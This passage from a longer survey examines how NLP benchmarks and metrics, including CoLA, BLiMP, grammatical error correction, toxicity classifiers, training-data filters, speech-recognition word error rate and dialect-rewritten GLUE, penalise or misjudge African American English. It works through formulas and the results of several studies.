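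Nobody seems to have repeated these tagging and parsing tests on the language models of 2026. The closest recent work is *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), which tests whether models can spot AAE features. It uses 100 excerpts from interviews between AAE speakers and Black interviewers they knew well. A linguist marked five features in the excerpts, including the null copula and habitual "be". Precision is the share of a model's detections that are right, recall is the share of real cases it finds, and F1 combines the two. The scores below are averages over the five features.

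| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Classifier from 2022, trained for the task | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The language models wrote their own instructions for these runs, after being warned that they had been reporting too many features. Even so, about four in ten of the detections by the two configurations without reasoning were wrong. A developer who used one of them to decide which "errors" in a text are really dialect would excuse many that aren't dialect. These are small models from April 2025, and each feature occurred in only 11 to 30 excerpts, so the figures are weak evidence about the best models available now. An earlier comparison, *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English*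 (2025), also found language models promising, but recency and unrelated features of the text influenced their answers.

### When the answer key is a grammar norm

In parsing, the answer key describes the structure of a sentence that someone wrote. Other tasks involve judging whether the sentence is correct, which depends on the variety used as the standard.

The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), published by Alex Warstadt and colleagues in 2018, contains about 10,600 English sentences from linguistics books and articles, each labelled "acceptable" or "unacceptable". It became one of the nine tasks in GLUE, for some years the main benchmark for English language understanding. "They walking too fast" is grammatical in African American English but unacceptable under the Standard American English norm behind such labels.

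CoLA's usual score is the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the key and 0 for guessing. If TP and TN are the sentences correctly accepted and rejected, and FP and FN those wrongly accepted and rejected, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose a test labels 70 sentences acceptable and 30 unacceptable, but 10 of the 30 are grammatical in AAE. A model that knows only SAE can score 1.00. A model that knows both grammars and accepts those 10 sentences scores (70 × 20) ÷ √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20), or about 0.76. The penalty in CoLA is probably much smaller, because linguists invented most of its unacceptable sentences to illustrate points of theory, and few are likely to be grammatical in AAE.

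BLiMP, a benchmark from 2020, uses 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs instead of labelling single sentences. A language model earns a point when it gives the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability than the unacceptable one. The sets on subject-verb agreement contain contrasts like "The teacher walks home" and "The teacher walk home". AAE allows the second sentence and often the first as well, because the -s ending is optional for many speakers. When both sentences are acceptable, the pair has no right answer unless the test specifies a variety.

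The same kind of comparison is useful when nobody treats either option as an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six language models the beginning of a real tweet, "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as the continuation. All six preferred SAE continuations overall, most strongly after AAE syntax. This preference partly reflects how rare AAE forms are in the training data, so it doesn't prove that the models class AAE as wrong. But anyone who uses a model's probabilities to measure fluency will still give AAE lower scores.

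To convert CoLA into AAE, AAE speakers would have to judge the whole set again, as well as the sentences being rewritten. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models, describes the rules that Caleb Ziems and colleagues wrote for an AAE version of GLUE as "meaning-preserving". The original labels should then still hold for a task about meaning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. But CoLA's labels concern whether a sentence's form is acceptable. A rule that deletes "is" can turn an acceptable SAE sentence into an acceptable AAE one, but it can't be used to identify sentences that were unacceptable in SAE and might be acceptable in AAE.

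### Correctors and the edits they should make

Grammatical error correction uses an even stricter answer key. The system edits a text, and the scorer compares its edits with a human annotator's. If an annotator who doesn't know AAE has changed "be" to "is" in "He be working", a system that leaves "be" unchanged is scored as missing a correction.

| Corrector's output | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
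| He is working | Changed: he is working now | 1 |
| He usually works | Kept | 0 |
| He be working | Kept | 0 |

The only output to score a point is the one that alters what the writer said.

Researchers knew early on that one annotator's edits can miss acceptable corrections. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* notes that a sentence often has several. The organisers let the competing teams propose alternatives after seeing the answer key, and the original annotator judged them. The paper still advises later researchers to score without the alternatives, for a fairer comparison, presumably because systems that had not taken part had no chance to propose their own. The essays came from students in Singapore, and noun number was one of the five error types, so "equipments" could have been disputed here just as in the English tests of the 1990s.

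The choice of reference correction can change which system scores highest. *Toward Robust Evaluation for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (Rozovskaya and Roth, 2026) uses the "closest gold" method, which compares a system's output with the nearest valid correction. Under this method, GPT-4 beat the traditional systems in almost all the languages tested, so the usual references had been penalising valid corrections. However, the method doesn't help writers of African American English, because an annotator who follows Standard American English will still change "they walking" to "they are walking".

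Correcting a text to SAE is reasonable when the user wants SAE or the product or test names it as the target. Someone who asks for help with a job application in standard English wants "they walking" changed to "they are walking", and a corrector that leaves it alone has failed. Most people who use such a tool probably want SAE, and learners of English certainly need to know what an examiner will accept. But "He is working" is a mistranslation even for a user who wants SAE, and this defence doesn't cover a tool that marks AAE in a text message or a line of dialogue as an error when nobody has asked for SAE. Organisers of correction tasks already distinguish minimal edits from rewriting for fluency, and could also state the target variety.

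Little published work seems to test current correctors on dialect text, so we don't know how often they make these mistakes. Nguyen, Taslimipoor and Yuan (2025), in *What can NLP do for linguistics?*, propose that linguists use correctors to find recurring departures from the standard in texts from a little-studied variety. A regular pattern among these "errors" may be a dialect feature that nobody has yet described.

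### Toxicity labels

Websites use toxicity classifiers to hide or flag abusive posts, and developers of language models use them to clean training data. The classifiers learn from posts that human annotators have labelled. Maarten Sap and colleagues examined such data in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), using the tweet model from 2016 to estimate which posts were in AAE. In several widely used datasets, AAE posts were more likely to have labels such as "offensive" and "abusive". Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. One classifier flagged nearly half of the AAE tweets that were labelled harmless in its own dataset.

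A higher rate of "offensive" labels would not be a bias if the AAE tweets in the sample really were more abusive. In a further experiment that addresses this, the same team asked people to label AAE tweets and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from what the annotators believed about the dialect. The experiment can't rule out that some relaxed their standards out of politeness towards Black authors. But Mire and colleagues note that people who don't speak AAE often perceive it as obscene, and an annotator who did so would make the kind of error that knowing the dialect corrects.

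A similar remedy works for software. *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (2024) trained a detector of social bias to recognise dialect as well, which made it fairer on AAE texts and also improved its results on other texts. Previlon, Rozet and colleagues (2024) observe that when developers do consider AAE's grammar, they often remove or neutralise the differences. Rewriting posts into SAE before scoring them, for example, might reduce false alarms, but it would also lose the meaning of habitual "be" whenever the rewriting went wrong.

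It is less clear which features of AAE set off the classifiers. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, separate grammar from vocabulary, and the remedy depends on which matters more. A classifier needs context if the cause is profanity between friends, but more AAE in its training data if the cause is the null copula. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that the common cause is moderation systems responding to a post's surface features rather than what it does. Such a system would flag friendly banter that looks like abuse and miss a polite message from someone trying to exploit a child. The paper tested five open systems in eleven languages and found one that made both kinds of mistake in the same language. That is weak support for a general claim, and most of the evidence on dialects still concerns English.

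Detectors can also miss harmful text because of its dialect. *DIA-HARM* (2026), a study of disinformation detectors across 50 English dialects, uses the example of a false claim that cold weather causes flu, written in SAE and in Jamaican Creole. A detector that recognises only the SAE wording may let the Creole version through. Jamaican readers would then get less protection from the same software that flags too many harmless AAE posts.

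### Quality filters for training data

The web contains a lot of spam, so language model developers filter pages by "quality" scores. They often train a small classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and other trusted sources from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that resemble the trusted ones.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not track whether news was factual or whether a book had won literary prizes. School newspapers are mostly in Standard American English and their topics differ from place to place, so the study does not test the effect of dialect. But it shows that the filter mainly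 measures similarity to certain sources, so a low score is weak evidence that a text is bad.

Deas, Vente and colleagues ran the tweet model on twelve open collections of training text for *Data Caricatures* (2025). They estimated that AAE makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents, or roughly one in 14,000 to one in 550. The share was 0.0009% in a collection that keeps only educational pages, which they treated as a baseline. Many AAE speakers use SAE when they write for the web, so a low share doesn't by itself mean that filters removed anything.

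The figures also depend on a model trained on tweets. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics checked a sample of what it had found in C4, a well-known collection:

| Model's probability of AAE | Texts in C4 | Share in which speakers found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
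| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The model was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Weighted by the size of each confidence band, only about 42% of these texts contained AAE. Texts wrongly labelled as AAE probably inflate the published shares, but the model must also miss some AAE, and nobody has measured how much.

The speakers also judged that native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered version of C4. Some of these texts came from companies imitating AAE in advertisements. About 12% of the AAE-labelled documents shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this material would learn an unusual version of AAE, regardless of how much of it there was.

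The clearest evidence of removal comes from C4's block list, which discards any page that contains a listed word. Most of the listed words are obscenities. According to the counts in *Data Caricatures*, the list cut the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million (about 8%), and the AAE-labelled documents from 447,032 to 280,604 (37%). Null copulas, the feature detected most often before the cut, became far less prominent after it. Some of the removed pages were plainly offensive, and the speakers rated many of them unsuitable for a language model to produce. But the list discards a page whether the word appears in an insult, a quotation or a joke, and any AAE grammar on the page is lost too.

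Deas and colleagues then tried 16 newer filters on web documents that the tweet model had labelled either AAE or white-aligned with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen, including the language and toxicity filters, were more likely to remove the AAE documents. The findings about langid.py and offensive tweets therefore also apply to tools that developers have used for recent training data. Results for the quality filters were mixed. Two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text, the opposite of what one would expect if resemblance to Wikipedia always counted against AAE.

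The result needs some caution because the documents were not matched pairs, and the AAE ones were about a third shorter on average. In C4, speakers found AAE features in only about 30% of texts with such a high probability. If the same is true of this collection, many of the "AAE" documents were keyword lists that any good filter should remove. When Deas and colleagues tested more reliable AAE, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than tweets and song lyrics. They had no SAE conversations for comparison, so it is unknown whether the filters would have scored the same conversations higher in SAE. Rewriting the transcripts in SAE and scoring both versions would answer that directly.

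Developers currently have little reason to run such a test. They usually judge a filter by the benchmark scores of a model trained on the text it keeps. *Data Caricatures* points out that these benchmarks draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter could therefore discard every AAE document with little effect on the model's scores.

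## Speech recognition and word error rate, 2017 to 2026

Professionals who transcribe the same recording produce different texts, and a speech recogniser's score depends on which text it is compared with. This matters for AAE because a transcriber can change its grammar to SAE and regard this as light tidying.

### How word error rate works

To compute word error rate (WER), a program lines up the system's transcript with a human reference in the way that needs the fewest changes. The rate is

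WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N.

S is the number of substitutions (reference words that the system replaced with other words), D the number of deletions (reference words it left out), I the number of insertions (words it added) and N the number of words in the reference. A perfect match scores 0. The rate can exceed 1 because a system can add any number of words.

Take "they walking too fast" again. A verbatim reference keeps the four words as spoken, while a standardised reference adds "are" and has five.

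| System's transcript | WER, verbatim reference | WER, standardised reference |
|---|---|---|
| they walking too fast | 0 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| they are walking too fast | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| they working too fast | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| they are working too fast | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

Scoring against the verbatim reference counts the added "are" as an error, but the faithful transcript scores no better than "they are working too fast" when the reference is standardised.

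A court needs a transcript of the words as spoken, while someone who orders the minutes of a meeting may want the wording tidied. Either kind of transcript can be an appropriate reference, but problems arise when a benchmark doesn't specify which kind it uses, or when its transcribers weren't told.

### The racial gap in commercial systems

*Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* describes two 2017 studies of YouTube's automatic captions. Tatman found particularly high error rates for speakers from Scotland and the American state of Georgia, and Tatman and Kasten found that the captions were worse for African American speakers.

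In the best-known test, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection transcribed by linguists, and those with white speakers came from a similar project in California. The researchers matched 2,141 short clips from each group by speaker age, gender and clip length.

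The average WER was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Every system had a higher WER for Black speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate (0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers), and Apple's was the least (0.45 and 0.23). If a WER above 0.5 makes a transcript useless, the transcripts were useless for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

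Speech recognition errors were more common where people used more features of African American English (AAE). A linguist counted AAE features in 150 clips, and the team divided each count by the number of words. The average was 0.19 features per word in Princeville, North Carolina; 0.088 in Washington, DC; and 0.047 in Rochester, New York. Median word error rates fell in the same order, from 0.38 to 0.31 to 0.20, and Rochester's was close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. The Princeville interviews were older and recorded on cassette tape, which may account for some of the difference.

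Speech recognisers of that period usually combined a model of sounds with a language model, which predicts the next word from the words before it. Koenecke and colleagues blamed the model of sounds. They could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tested three public ones, including GPT-2, on the human transcripts. On average, all three predicted the Black speakers' words more easily. Yet GPT-2 gave "he a pastor" a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) of 305, against 67 for "he's a pastor".

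These two results are compatible. The coded clips contained only about one grammatical feature of AAE per 94 words, so an average over all words can easily hide a problem with those features. To find it, researchers have to look at the features one by one.

Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested how well speech recognisers transcribe habitual "be", which marks a recurring action or state. They found 376 cases of it in CORAAL and 2,974 of other uses, such as "they might be in the house". They ran the recordings through Google's commercial system and DeepSpeech, an open one, first as single utterances and then as the speaker's whole turn. A transcript counted as correct if "be" kept its grammatical role, and people checked the doubtful cases by hand.

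| System and recording | Other "be", % correct | Habitual "be", % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Google, single utterance | 71.6 | 32.7 |
| Google, whole turn | 76.9 | 28.5 |
| DeepSpeech, single utterance | 39.2 | 8.0 |
| DeepSpeech, whole turn | 49.3 | 14.9 |

Pronunciation is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because the word sounds the same in both columns. The gap also remained after the researchers allowed for speech rate and background noise. More context made Google's system more accurate on other uses of "be" but slightly less accurate on the habitual use. That would make sense if the system was using the surrounding words to predict what an SAE speaker would have said.

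Recognition was also worse for the words around habitual "be". In single utterances, Google's error rate for the words before it was 0.55, compared with 0.37 for the words before other uses of "be". Much of this difference disappeared once Martin and Tang accounted for whether the system had recognised "be" itself, which suggests that an error on one word makes errors on neighbouring words more likely.

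WER is a poor measure of how serious such mistakes are. A system might transcribe Martin and Tang's example "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30". This turns a statement about a habit into one about a plan, but the WER is 1/7, the same as for leaving out "my". In this case WER understates an error that harms the speaker.

### Errors by court reporters

Benchmarks use human transcripts as the correct answer, but people also mishear AAE. American court reporters, who produce the official record of a trial, need 95% or 98% accuracy to be certified, but certification doesn't measure how well they transcribe dialects. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues gave certified reporters in Philadelphia recordings of everyday AAE. Each reporter transcribed 83 sentences, according to Defender Network.

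Court reporters transcribing testimony by African Americans got 82.9% of the words right, Our Weekly (2019) reported. Errors changed the content of the speech in 31% of the 2,241 transcriptions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019). At 83 sentences per reporter, the 2,241 transcriptions imply 27 reporters.

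Pulse Uganda's *Speaking black dialect in courtrooms can have striking consequences* gives an example in which a court reporter transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood". The speaker meant that a man is not usually in the area, but the reporter's version puts other people there in the future. It also has a null copula ("We going"), a feature of the dialect, so the reporter seems to have recognised the dialect without understanding the sentence. If this transcript were a benchmark's reference, a system that transcribed the speaker's words exactly would get a WER of 4/7, or 0.57.

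The reporters had earned their certificates on other material, so the shortfall may not be due to dialect alone. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, compared AAE and SAE more directly by testing private transcription services that American courts and lawyers regularly use. Human transcribers and AI both made more mistakes on AAE, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in ways that mattered legally.

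Jones and colleagues opposed bringing interpreters into court for AAE speakers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), they wanted the court reporters' certification exam to test accuracy in AAE as well as SAE. Benchmark designers could test the people who write their reference transcripts in the same way.

### Six transcripts of the same ten hours

Even transcribers who hear every word correctly have to decide what to write. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, measured how much those decisions matter. They took about ten hours of interviews from CORAAL and collected six transcripts of each: the linguists' original, two by professional transcribers at the company Rev, one from the company Amberscript, and one each from Rev's speech recogniser and OpenAI's Whisper. The order form for one of the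 two professional Rev transcripts gave the accent as "Other African American".

To compare two human versions, the researchers treated one as the reference and the other as a system's output. The error rates ranged from about 10% to 20%, even though the researchers had ordered verbatim transcripts from both companies. The two Rev versions were closest to each other, while the linguists' and Amberscript's were furthest apart.

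These differences are large compared with the error rates that developers advertise. Martin and Tang quote 6.7% for Google's system and 7.5% for DeepSpeech, both from the developers' own tests. A second professional transcriber would have had a higher error rate than that on these interviews.

Heuser and colleagues then wrote automatic tests to find the sources of the differences. The largest group came from fillers such as "um", false starts and repetitions, which one transcriber keeps and another leaves out. The next largest came from grammar that differs between AAE and SAE. Choices between forms such as "gonna" and "going to" accounted for very little.

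A system's WER varied by about 5 points depending on which human transcript it was scored against. Rev's recogniser scored about equally well against the linguists' version and both Rev versions, but worse against Amberscript's. Its output also reflected many of the same choices as the work of Rev's transcribers, on which it was trained. When a company tests its system on its own staff's transcripts, the system therefore scores better for matching their habits as well as for recognising speech accurately.

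Rev's style guide helps explain the differences in grammar, because it told transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". It also expected them to know the rules of American English grammar or look them up. For most Standard American English speech, a transcriber can both follow the conventions and keep what was said. But in "they walking too fast", following the conventions means adding "are" and keeping what was said means leaving it out, so two careful transcribers can produce different references.

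Heuser and colleagues suggest that Rev clarify the guide with examples and perhaps let customers choose whether to keep a dialect's grammar. They also conclude that a single reference may not support firm claims about a system's performance.

The study had no SAE recordings for comparison. People say "um" and restart their sentences in every variety, so only part of the 5-point uncertainty in a single WER comes from dialect.

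### How much of the gap is system failure

The choice of reference transcript can move scores by 5 points, but 206 pairs of short phrases in Koenecke and colleagues' data are the strongest evidence that the references did not cause the racial gap in commercial systems. In each pair, a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age said the same five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a". The human transcripts were identical, so differences in grammar could not affect the comparison.

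| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| IBM | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Google | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Microsoft | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The average error rate was again about twice as high for Black speakers, at 0.19 compared with 0.10 for white speakers. The systems were getting ordinary words wrong, which counts as an error whichever variety is the standard. Spelling can't explain the gap either. The researchers had changed "aks" to "ask" in the reference transcripts, because none of the systems used the dialect spelling, and had removed fillers and swear words from both the references and the systems' output.

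A rough calculation from the same study's figures also suggests that grammatical differences explain little of the gap. The clips whose features were counted averaged 47 words and 0.5 grammatical features of AAE. If the systems wrote the SAE form every time, and each change caused one word error, this would add 0.5/47, or about 1 percentage point, to the Black speakers' error rate. The full gap was 16 points. Some features would cause more than one word error, but even tripling the estimate would account for only about 3 of those points.

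The white speakers in the comparison were all in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the difference could be regional. More importantly, a phrase that both groups said word for word is unlikely to contain AAE grammar. The test shows that pronunciation alone can cause a large gap, but it can't measure what grammar adds.

### The null copula and consonant clusters

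In November 2026, Mojarad and Tang addressed the question of grammar using 10,036 utterances (stretches of speech between two pauses) selected from 223 speakers in CORAAL. They compared the null copula with consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker drops the last consonant of a word such as "test" and says "tes". Cluster reduction is very common in AAE but also occurs in other varieties, including SAE.

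The study tested five systems as released: two versions of Kaldi, which has a separate language model; two versions of wav2vec 2.0, used here without one; and the smallest English version of Whisper. For each system, a statistical model estimated how many points each feature added to the WER in utterances that contained only that kind of feature, allowing for the speaker's age and gender.

| System | Overall WER, % | Points added by null copula | Points added by cluster reduction |
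|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training speech | 56.4 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training speech | 55.3 | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, base | 47.9 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 42.1 | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| Whisper, smallest English version | 28.5 | 11.7 | 0.5 |

The null copula had a large effect in every system. The effect of cluster reduction on the whole utterance was clearly different from zero only for the large wav2vec model. Counting each cluster separately raised the largest estimate to 3.2 points, a third of the smallest null-copula effect. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2025) similarly put the effect of cluster reduction at about 3 points for the same large wav2vec model, with or without an added language model.

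The odds that a system transcribed a word exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the full consonant cluster as when the speaker reduced it. One wrong word has little effect on the score of a whole utterance, but cluster reduction is so common that these errors can add up over a long recording.

#### When both features occur together

Martin and Tang's results for habitual "be" suggested that one error might make the next more likely. The 2026 study tested this on 2,439 utterances that contained a place for each feature. In simplified form, the model was

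WER = w + aC + bR + cCR.

Here w is the error rate with neither feature, C is 1 if the copula is missing and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if a cluster is reduced and 0 otherwise. If each feature increases the other's effect on the error rate, c is above zero.

Adding the term c did not improve the model for any of the five systems. Its estimates were all slightly below zero, so the effects appear simply to add up. This is quite uncertain, because the combined effect could be up to about 8 points smaller or 4 points larger than the sum. There was also little for c to amplify, since b was close to zero. Cluster reduction has a clearer effect on whether the systems wrote the cluster words exactly, but a separate analysis of that outcome found no compounding either.

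If the effects are additive, a developer can measure each feature separately instead of testing every combination. Mojarad and Tang warn that two grammatical features, such as the null copula and habitual "be", might still compound each other's effects.

#### How the reference counts an added "are"

CORAAL's transcribers wrote grammar as spoken but gave most pronunciations their standard spelling. A system that adds "are" to "they walking" is therefore charged with an insertion error. A system that writes "tes" when the speaker pronounced "test" that way is also marked wrong, even though it copied the sound correctly. wav2vec was often observed to do this, but the cases were not counted. Some of its apparent errors on consonant clusters may therefore be metric bias, but its null-copula errors can't be, because a faithful transcript would match the reference.

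The study did not examine what the systems wrote where the copula was missing. One inserted word adds 12.5 points to the WER of an eight-word utterance. If utterances averaged seven to ten words, a system that always added the verb and made no other extra mistakes would therefore show an effect of 10 to 14 points. A user who wants tidied text would not consider those insertions errors.

A null copula can also raise WER slightly, even when the system makes the same errors, because the utterance has one fewer easy word. Two errors in an eight-word utterance give a WER of 25%. If the speaker adds "are" and the system recognises it, the same two errors give 2/9, or 22%.

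Other evidence suggests that the systems did make more recognition errors. In all five, words with consonant clusters were less likely to be transcribed correctly when the utterance had a null copula elsewhere. The odds of an exact match were about 1.3 to 1.6 times as high when the copula was present. An inserted "are" does not make another word wrong, so insertions cannot explain all of the errors.

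Differences between recordings could have contributed to both results. The interviews date from 1966 to 2019, and the ratio of null to full copulas varied across the collection. The analysis did not adjust for this. If null copulas came more often from poor recordings, some of the errors attributed to grammar would be due to audio quality.

Systems that made fewer errors overall did not handle the null copula better. The larger version of wav2vec made fewer errors than the base version, and so did the Kaldi version with more training data, but both lost more points on the null copula than the versions they outperformed. Whisper had by far the lowest error rate and still lost 11.7 points. The test included no larger Whisper model and none of the newer recognisers built around large language models, which might be more likely to write standard grammar.

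### Systems released from 2021 to 2025

In *Connecting the Dots* (October 2026), Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether training newer systems on far more speech is enough to close such gaps. They used 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of recordings of people speaking English with many different accents. For each set, they measured the difference in WER between a mainstream American or southern British accent and the accent with the highest average error rate.

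The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American English and the English of Vietnamese speakers. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the British and Irish set, it grew again with each of the last releases and returned to its average for the whole period.

Nearly all the speakers read from a script, which makes the results less useful for studying dialect grammar but much easier to interpret. The script is the reference transcript, so nobody had to decide whether to tidy the speaker's words. When NVIDIA's Canary system, released in 2025, transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty", that was a recognition error rather than a difference in transcription conventions.

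The comparison exaggerates the typical gap because it uses the accent with the highest error rate in each set. In the only set of unscripted speech, the American sample was a single recording of one of the authors. Most of the other speakers had learned English as a second language. African American English (AAE) was not among the accents, so the study can't show whether the gap for AAE has shrunk since 2020.

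Progress was also uneven. On one test set, the WER for English speakers whose first language was Nkore, spoken in Uganda, rose by 65 percentage points between a Whisper model and Meta's MMS, released five months later. MMS was meant to cover many more languages, so the technology as a whole had not declined. But a developer who switched to MMS would have made the product useless for these speakers, with little warning from the usual benchmarks. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports used data chosen to include a range of accents.

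### Scoring with more than one correct transcript

Improving speech recognition systems can't fix bias in the reference transcripts used to score them. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues, 2026) points out that WER assumes one correct transcript, often in the prestige variety. It argues that members of the affected communities should help decide what counts as correct. Scoring methods can then accept more than one transcript.

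The simplest method is to use several references and keep the best score:

WER = the smallest value of (Sᵣ + Dᵣ + Iᵣ) ÷ Nᵣ over all references r.

When a speaker says "they walking too fast" and the references include both that wording and "they are walking too fast", a transcript that matches either one scores 0. Transcribing "walking" as "working" still counts as an error, so "they working too fast" scores 0.25. "They are working too fast" contains the same error but scores 0.20, because its nearest reference is one word longer. Dividing by the same number of words each time removes this small advantage for the standard form.

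Writing out every acceptable transcript of a recording quickly becomes impractical. A recording with ten null copulas has 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions if each verb can be present or absent. A single reference that marks each of these verbs as optional is easier to write, provided the scoring program accepts either form.

Somebody still has to decide which alternatives are acceptable. Adding "are" to "they walking" keeps the meaning, but "he is working" should not be an alternative to "he be working", because they mean different things. Collecting more transcripts from people who don't know the dialect can make scoring less accurate. If "We going to be in this neighborhood" became an accepted reference, a system could make the court reporter's mistake and still get a word error rate of 0.

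Accepting both forms also gives the same score to a system that adds a verb at every null copula and one that never does, though only the second is fit for a court record. It would help to report a second figure alongside the WER: the share of null copulas to which the system added a verb. Mojarad and Tang propose a similar analysis, in which researchers check whether a system kept a dialect form, replaced it with the standard one, or wrote something else.

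Arabic speakers learn to write Modern Standard Arabic at school but speak dialects that have no agreed spelling. Two careful transcribers of Egyptian Arabic can spell the same word differently, and ordinary WER counts the difference as a substitution error. In 2017 Ahmed Ali and colleagues proposed WERd, or "WER for dialects", which accepts the system's word as a match for the reference word if a table lists the two as variants of each other. They built the table automatically from spelling variants of words and phrases on Twitter. In their tests on Egyptian Arabic, they found that WERd measured recognisers' performance better than ordinary WER did.

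Koenecke and colleagues applied a small version of this idea by hand, replacing "gonna" with "going to" and "tryna" with "trying to" in both the references and the systems' transcripts. A table that accepted "dat" for "that" and "tes" for "test" would similarly stop penalising wav2vec for spelling words as AAE speakers pronounce them.

The table can hide real errors when a reduced form is also a word. Someone who drops the last consonant of "guessed" says "guess". If the table treats the two as variants, the scorer will also accept "guess" when the speaker clearly said "guessed" and the system got the tense wrong. A longer table hides more real errors, and a table built for only one variety would make its speakers' scores look better than they should. The same rules therefore have to apply to both sides of any comparison, and people who speak the dialect have to check a sample of the accepted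 variants against the recordings.

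## Benchmarks rewritten into other dialects, 2022 to 2026

To test a language model on a dialect, researchers take an existing benchmark, rewrite its questions in the dialect, keep the answer key and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. This avoids a problem with scoring transcripts, which is that two careful people can transcribe the same recording differently. An exam question usually has the same right answer in every dialect, so researchers don't have to decide whose wording is correct.

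Suppose a model answers n questions in both versions. It gets a of them right both times, b right only in SAE and c right only in the dialect. The gap in accuracy is

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n.

These benchmarks do not grade the model's own grammar, so a clearly lower score on the rewritten questions points to a failure of the system rather than bias in the metric. This holds only if speakers would accept the rewritten questions as their dialect and the original answers are still correct. If a question was garbled in rewriting, a wrong answer is not evidence that the model has difficulty with the dialect.

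### Rewriting by rule

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) converts GLUE, the benchmark that includes CoLA, into AAE with rules for 11 features. The rules change grammatical structures in SAE sentences, so "He doesn't have a camera" becomes "He don't have no camera". It also uses a dictionary to swap words and spellings.

AAE speakers in Atlanta checked 2,556 rewritten sentences, with three speakers checking each one. By majority vote, they accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes, depending on the rule, but all three accepted only 58% of the changes from "there is" to "it's" or "dey". The speakers also built a smaller test set, in which they replaced unnatural rewrites with their own. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, classified the sentiment of SAE sentences correctly 94.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the rule-made AAE sentences and 92.0% for the speakers' set.

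*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 rules and 50 dialects of English. The rules come from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record how common each of 235 features is in each variety. The program always applies a feature that is obligatory in the chosen dialect and applies a rare one 30% of the time. One rule changes "There's some food in the fridge" to "It's some food in the fridge".

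Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects checked about 19,000 sentence pairs. Every rule with at least five judged examples was right more than 81% of the time. Only one of the 72 spoke urban AAE, so there is little evidence for the AAE rules except those that speakers had already judged for VALUE.

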